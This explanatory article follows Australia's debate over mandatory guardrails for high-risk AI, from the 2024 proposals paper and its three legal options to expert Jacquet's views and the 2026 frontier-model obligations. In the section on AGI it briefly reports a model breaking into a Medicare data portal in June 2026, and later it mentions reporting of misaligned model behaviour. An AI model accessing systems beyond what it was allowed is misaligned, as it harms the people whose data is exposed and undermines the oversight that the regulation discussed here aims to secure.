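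## Does she think rules for high-risk AI should be mandatory?

Jacquet does not appear to have said publicly whether the government should have made its 2024 guardrails mandatory. She has said a lot about what form AI law should take, but those comments do little to answer the question, because a law can be flexible and still binding.

### From the 2023 consultation to the AI Expert Group

In 2023 the government asked whether existing law could handle the risks of AI and what else might be needed. The overwhelming view in submissions was that voluntary compliance with the AI Ethics Principles was no longer enough in high-risk settings, according to the Department of Industry, Science and Resources' proposals paper, *Safe and responsible AI in Australia* (2024). In its interim response of January 2024, the government agreed that voluntary commitments by companies could not prevent harm on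 their own. It planned to leave low-risk uses, such as planning parcel deliveries, largely alone. *Mandatory safety guardrails foreshadowed for high-risk AI* (Mellis and Gordon, 2024) lists critical infrastructure, medical devices and biometric identification as examples of high-risk contexts.

The government had therefore largely chosen its direction before Jacquet joined the AI Expert Group. Ed Husic, then the minister for industry and science, said the group had the skills to "steer the formation of mandatory guardrails", FST reported. The group's task was to advise on options for those guardrails. Someone could accept that task without having argued for mandatory rules, although a firm opponent would have been an odd choice.

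The department wrote the proposals paper, so its contents are not Jacquet's views. Gradient Institute's *Australian Government releases mandatory AI guardrails paper and voluntary AI safety standard* describes the work as done "in consultation with" the group, of which the institute's chief executive was a member. The department also drew on earlier submissions and talks with industry, academics and civil society. Another member, the law professor Kimberlee Weatherall, said she was "really pleased to see this paper out now for discussion" in ADM+S's *Australian Government proposes ‘Mandatory Guardrails’ for High-Risk AI*. Weatherall's comment does not endorse a particular law, but Jacquet seems to have said even less.

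### What the government proposed

Under the proposals, an organisation would decide whether its use of AI was high-risk by considering possible harm to:

- a person's human rights
- a person's physical or mental health or safety
- a person's legal position, or something similarly significant
- groups of people, including the collective rights of cultural groups
- the economy, society, the environment and the rule of law.

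It would then weigh how severe and widespread the harm could be. Software that uses CVs to decide who is suitable for a job would be high-risk, while software that fills in payroll forms from attendance records probably would not. The bank's loan model would very likely be high-risk, since a refusal can seriously affect someone's life and credit decisions were already among the high-risk uses identified abroad.

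The department asked whether people would prefer a fixed list of high-risk uses to principles. A list gives firms more certainty, but it can include harmless uses in a listed field and miss new high-risk ones. Principles cover new uses without an amendment, but they let each firm judge its own system, and a firm saves money by deciding that it is low-risk.

General-purpose AI models, which people can use or adapt for many purposes, needed separate treatment because nobody can foresee every use. The department proposed applying the guardrails to all such models. It also asked whether to identify the high-risk ones by the amount of computation used to train them, with possible thresholds of 10²⁵ or 10²⁶ floating-point operations (arithmetic steps). Companies training the most powerful models would have to report those training runs to the government.

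The mandatory list differed from the voluntary one mainly in its tenth guardrail, which replaced consultation with a conformity assessment to check that the organisation had met the guardrails. The developer, an outside body or a public authority could carry out the assessment before the system went on the market, and it would have to be repeated periodically and after changes that significantly affected compliance. An organisation that passed would receive a certificate it could show the public.

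This certificate would have covered a particular high-risk system, unlike an ISO/IEC 42001 certificate. It would also have created work in Jacquet's own field, certification. But if the government had let developers assess themselves, a certificate might have offered little more assurance than the developer's word.

Several guardrails resemble her advice. Organisations would have had to monitor their systems after launch. The Department of Industry, Science and Resources accepted that constant human involvement is sometimes impractical and can make a system less reliable. In those cases, it wanted people to be able to review and reverse decisions afterwards. Developers would have had to explain a system's limits to the organisations using it, with protection for trade secrets. Jacquet's support for practices like these is not evidence that she wanted Parliament to require them.

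### Three ways to make the guardrails law

The department offered three legal options, which would have worked differently for the bank.

Under the first option, the government would amend existing laws sector by sector. It could add the guardrails to consumer credit law, and the regulator that already supervises lenders would enforce them. Businesses know these laws, and officials could learn as they went. But the department expected this approach to be slow and uneven, because some regulators might lack the staff or the interest, and checks before launch would be possible only where existing law allowed them.

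The second option, framework legislation, would put common definitions and guardrails into one new law, but they would take effect only when other laws referred to them. Credit law could then adopt the same definition of high-risk AI as health law, and each regulator would use its existing penalties. If credit law covered only lenders, the guardrails might still not apply to the company that built the bank's model.

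The third option was an AI-specific Act with its own enforcement powers and an independent regulator, which could be a new body or an existing one. The Act could bind both the bank and the developer. Setting up the regulator would take time and money, and the Act might overlap with existing laws. To limit this, the department suggested that a sector's own law should take precedence where it gave equal or better protection.

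### How she would write the law

In her interview with Technology and Security, Jacquet said that "old fashioned regulation does not work". She meant prescriptive law, which spells out what people must do and is hard to amend when technology changes. But she does not think principles are enough either. Companies struggled to adopt privacy principles, she said, because they did not know what to do next. She prefers something closer to the European method, in which the law sets out principles, while standards and guidance supply the detail. She said financial regulators also gave firms directions and updated those directions as the technology matured. She did not call either system perfect.

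Her argument about where to put the detail does not settle whether the rules should be mandatory. Australia already has online safety rules that are binding and fairly easy to update. Under the Online Safety Act 2021, industry bodies write codes for their part of the internet, and the eSafety Commissioner can register a code or, if it falls short, impose a standard instead. According to the Department of Industry, Science and Resources, the commissioner asked for changes to a code on search engines to account for generative AI. The enforceable code took effect in March 2024, less than three years after Parliament passed the Act. On the podcast, Jacquet praised the commissioner's international work but did not discuss the codes.

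She also objects to "horizontal" regulation, a single law covering all sectors. She likes some aspects of the EU AI Act but says its breadth makes it hard to implement where other laws already exist. A company may have to follow cybersecurity, data and AI laws at once, in several countries. She says this is already causing friction, but she gives no example of two provisions that conflict. Her objection is persuasive for bank lending, which credit, privacy and discrimination laws already cover. It is weaker for companies that build AI models, because the department found that many Australian laws place duties on businesses that use AI, not on those that develop it.

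She told Technology and Security that she would "never advocate" a single approach to transparency for every case. A regulator needs records, while a customer needs to understand the possible benefits and harms. She recalled that organisations found it very hard to implement the British privacy regulator's guidance, which had four or five ways of explaining data use to different kinds of people. She thinks long privacy notices help neither the customer nor the company. Under her approach, a refused loan applicant would presumably get a short explanation they could act on, rather than the model's technical documentation.

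Jacquet wants experts to educate regulators before governments decide which laws to change, which is one reason she values mixed expert groups. On discrimination law, she deferred to "Lyria", presumably the legal scholar Lyria Bennett Moses, and praised her suggestions. So Jacquet seems open to changing at least some existing laws. She also called emotion recognition a terrible use of AI and said many countries had banned it because it is unreliable. She did not object to those bans, although a ban is about as prescriptive as a law can be.

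Framework legislation probably fits these views best of the department's three options, though she has not said so. It would give every sector the same core controls, keep the regulators that already know each industry, and leave room for standards to supply the detail. Amending laws one by one would also work within existing regimes, but it could produce the inconsistent requirements she complains about. An AI-specific Act looks like the worst fit because it would be a single law across all sectors, although the department's plan to let sector laws take precedence would partly address her objection.

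She could hold all of these views and still prefer no new law. Her advice to companies is the same either way. She warned that a firm that waits to see which regulations are coming will struggle to catch up.

### Frontier models and AGI

Jacquet told Technology and Security that frontier models, the most capable ones, would become much more prominent in 2026. She dislikes defining them by a number, as some regulations do, because the number will have to grow as the technology evolves. The department's suggested thresholds have this weakness. A fixed limit covers more ordinary models as computing gets cheaper, and it can miss a smaller model trained more efficiently.

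Still, a numerical threshold lets a company know before it starts training whether the rules apply. A test based on capabilities is closer to what people worry about, but often nobody can apply it until the model exists. A government could use a number as a first filter, let a regulator revise it, and extend the rules to other models that turn out to be dangerous. That would fit her preference for keeping details that may change out of the main law.

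She also said she is "not a believer in AGI", or artificial general intelligence, usually defined as AI that can match people across most intellectual tasks. She did not explain why, or say whether she doubts that AGI is possible, that it is near, or that the term is useful. Her view matters to the choice of law only if the case for regulating developers depends on AGI, and much of it does not. For example, a model broke into a Medicare data portal in June 2026, and that incident is relevant to regulation whether or not the model counts as AGI.

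Her more practical concern is the gap between safety researchers and the people who manage risk inside companies. For example, she said, researchers study how to stop frontier models from contributing to child sexual abuse material, but risk managers need to understand that research and use it when the models reach their organisations. She sees some conflict between the two fields and hopes for more cooperation, which she said had begun "a little bit" in some international forums.

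### Why the government dropped the 2024 proposal

According to *Taking responsibility* (Ornelas, Gordon and Mellis, 2024), the consultation ran from 5 September to 4 October 2024, and the government had published 275 submissions by 17 October. Those who wanted binding rules included Reset.Tech Australia, which campaigns for tougher regulation of technology companies, and the Human Technology Institute at the University of Technology Sydney, co-founded by Jacquet's fellow group member Ed Santow. The institute's submission, *Safe and Responsible AI in Australia* (2024), has the same title as the paper it answers.

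The Department of Industry, Science and Resources had itself made a strong case for acting early. AI can spread harm quickly across the economy, and court cases are slow and expensive. People also struggle to use their existing rights when, like the refused loan applicant, they cannot find out how a system treated them.

Opponents worried more about the cost of new rules. When a Senate committee recommended a dedicated law for high-risk AI in November 2024, Coalition senators dissented and warned against overregulation. In August 2025 the Productivity Commission, an independent economic adviser to the government, urged it to pause the mandatory guardrails until it had reviewed the gaps in existing law. The commission saw AI-specific regulation as a last resort.

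Much of this dispute was about how well existing law worked. The department had found gaps in it, while the commission wanted a fuller review before the government added new rules. Jacquet's complaint about overlapping laws somewhat supports the commission's approach, because a review would show where new duties would duplicate existing ones. But a review takes time, and people whom existing law fails to protect would stay unprotected for longer.

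The National AI Plan of December 2025 relied on existing law and voluntary guidance. The government kept a regulatory system that its own department had called "not fit for purpose" fifteen months earlier. The plan matches Jacquet's preferences in one respect, since it builds on laws and regulators that organisations already know. It did not give standards any new legal force.

### The return to binding rules in 2026

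The government began to add binding rules again in July 2026, starting with data centres. Gilbert + Tobin reported that Albanese announced them in a speech at the University of Sydney, and that the new Office of AI would coordinate AI policy and regulation. Telecompaper's *Australian government to introduce mandatory national standards for AI data centres* reports that the government intended to combine its policies into one set of "Australian Standards for AI", replacing non-binding expectations for data centre developers. Despite the name, these are government rules, not ISO standards.

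The government's National AI Plan also outlined protections for consumers. According to Telecompaper's *Australian government outlines AI consumer safety priorities*, they include further privacy reforms and a "Digital Duty of Care", a planned law that would require AI companies to build in safety from the start. The plan therefore did not rule out new legislation altogether.

In September, PM&C, the prime minister's department, opened a consultation on the planned standards, mainly about data centres and the training of AI models in Australia. International Business Times' *Australia Moves to Legislate Mandatory AI Infrastructure Standards* (2026) lists the safety of frontier models among the consultation's subjects. cmwlsn (2026), a journalist who had covered the plans, was "pleasantly surprised" in *AI companies would need to report 'rogue' incidents under proposed laws* that the subject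 was included after experts had pressed for it.

The measures announced on 10 November went further. Frontier companies operating in Australia would have to let independent evaluators test their models, keep security controls in place during development and deployment, and quickly report incidents to the government. In *Australia rolls out new AI regulator, frontier model security obligations*, White also lists risk assessments and continuing disclosure of the companies' safety and security frameworks. The regulator could impose significant penalties. Xinhua reported that the review of AI cyber breaches also recommended that the government consider criminal penalties for the worst violations and mandatory reports of "misaligned" behaviour. This roughly means a model acting against what its developers or users intended.

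Telecompaper's *Australia plans AI safety regulator and mandatory incident reporting* describes these duties as part of the legislation for the Australian AI standards. Jacquet does not appear to have commented on them publicly, and her podcast interview came months earlier. Her objection to horizontal law applies less to these duties than to the 2024 proposal, because the duties cover a small group of developers whom existing laws often miss. Independent evaluation resembles the outside checking she favours. Lawmakers will still have to define a frontier model, and she has explained why she distrusts using a fixed number to do so.

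Under the November measures, a bank with a loan model would still be subject only to existing law and voluntary guidance, unless it also developed frontier models. As announced, the measures would require developers to report incidents to the government, but not to the businesses that use their models. The 2024 proposal would have required developers to share information about risks with those businesses. That would have done more to bring safety research into everyday risk management, as Jacquet wants.
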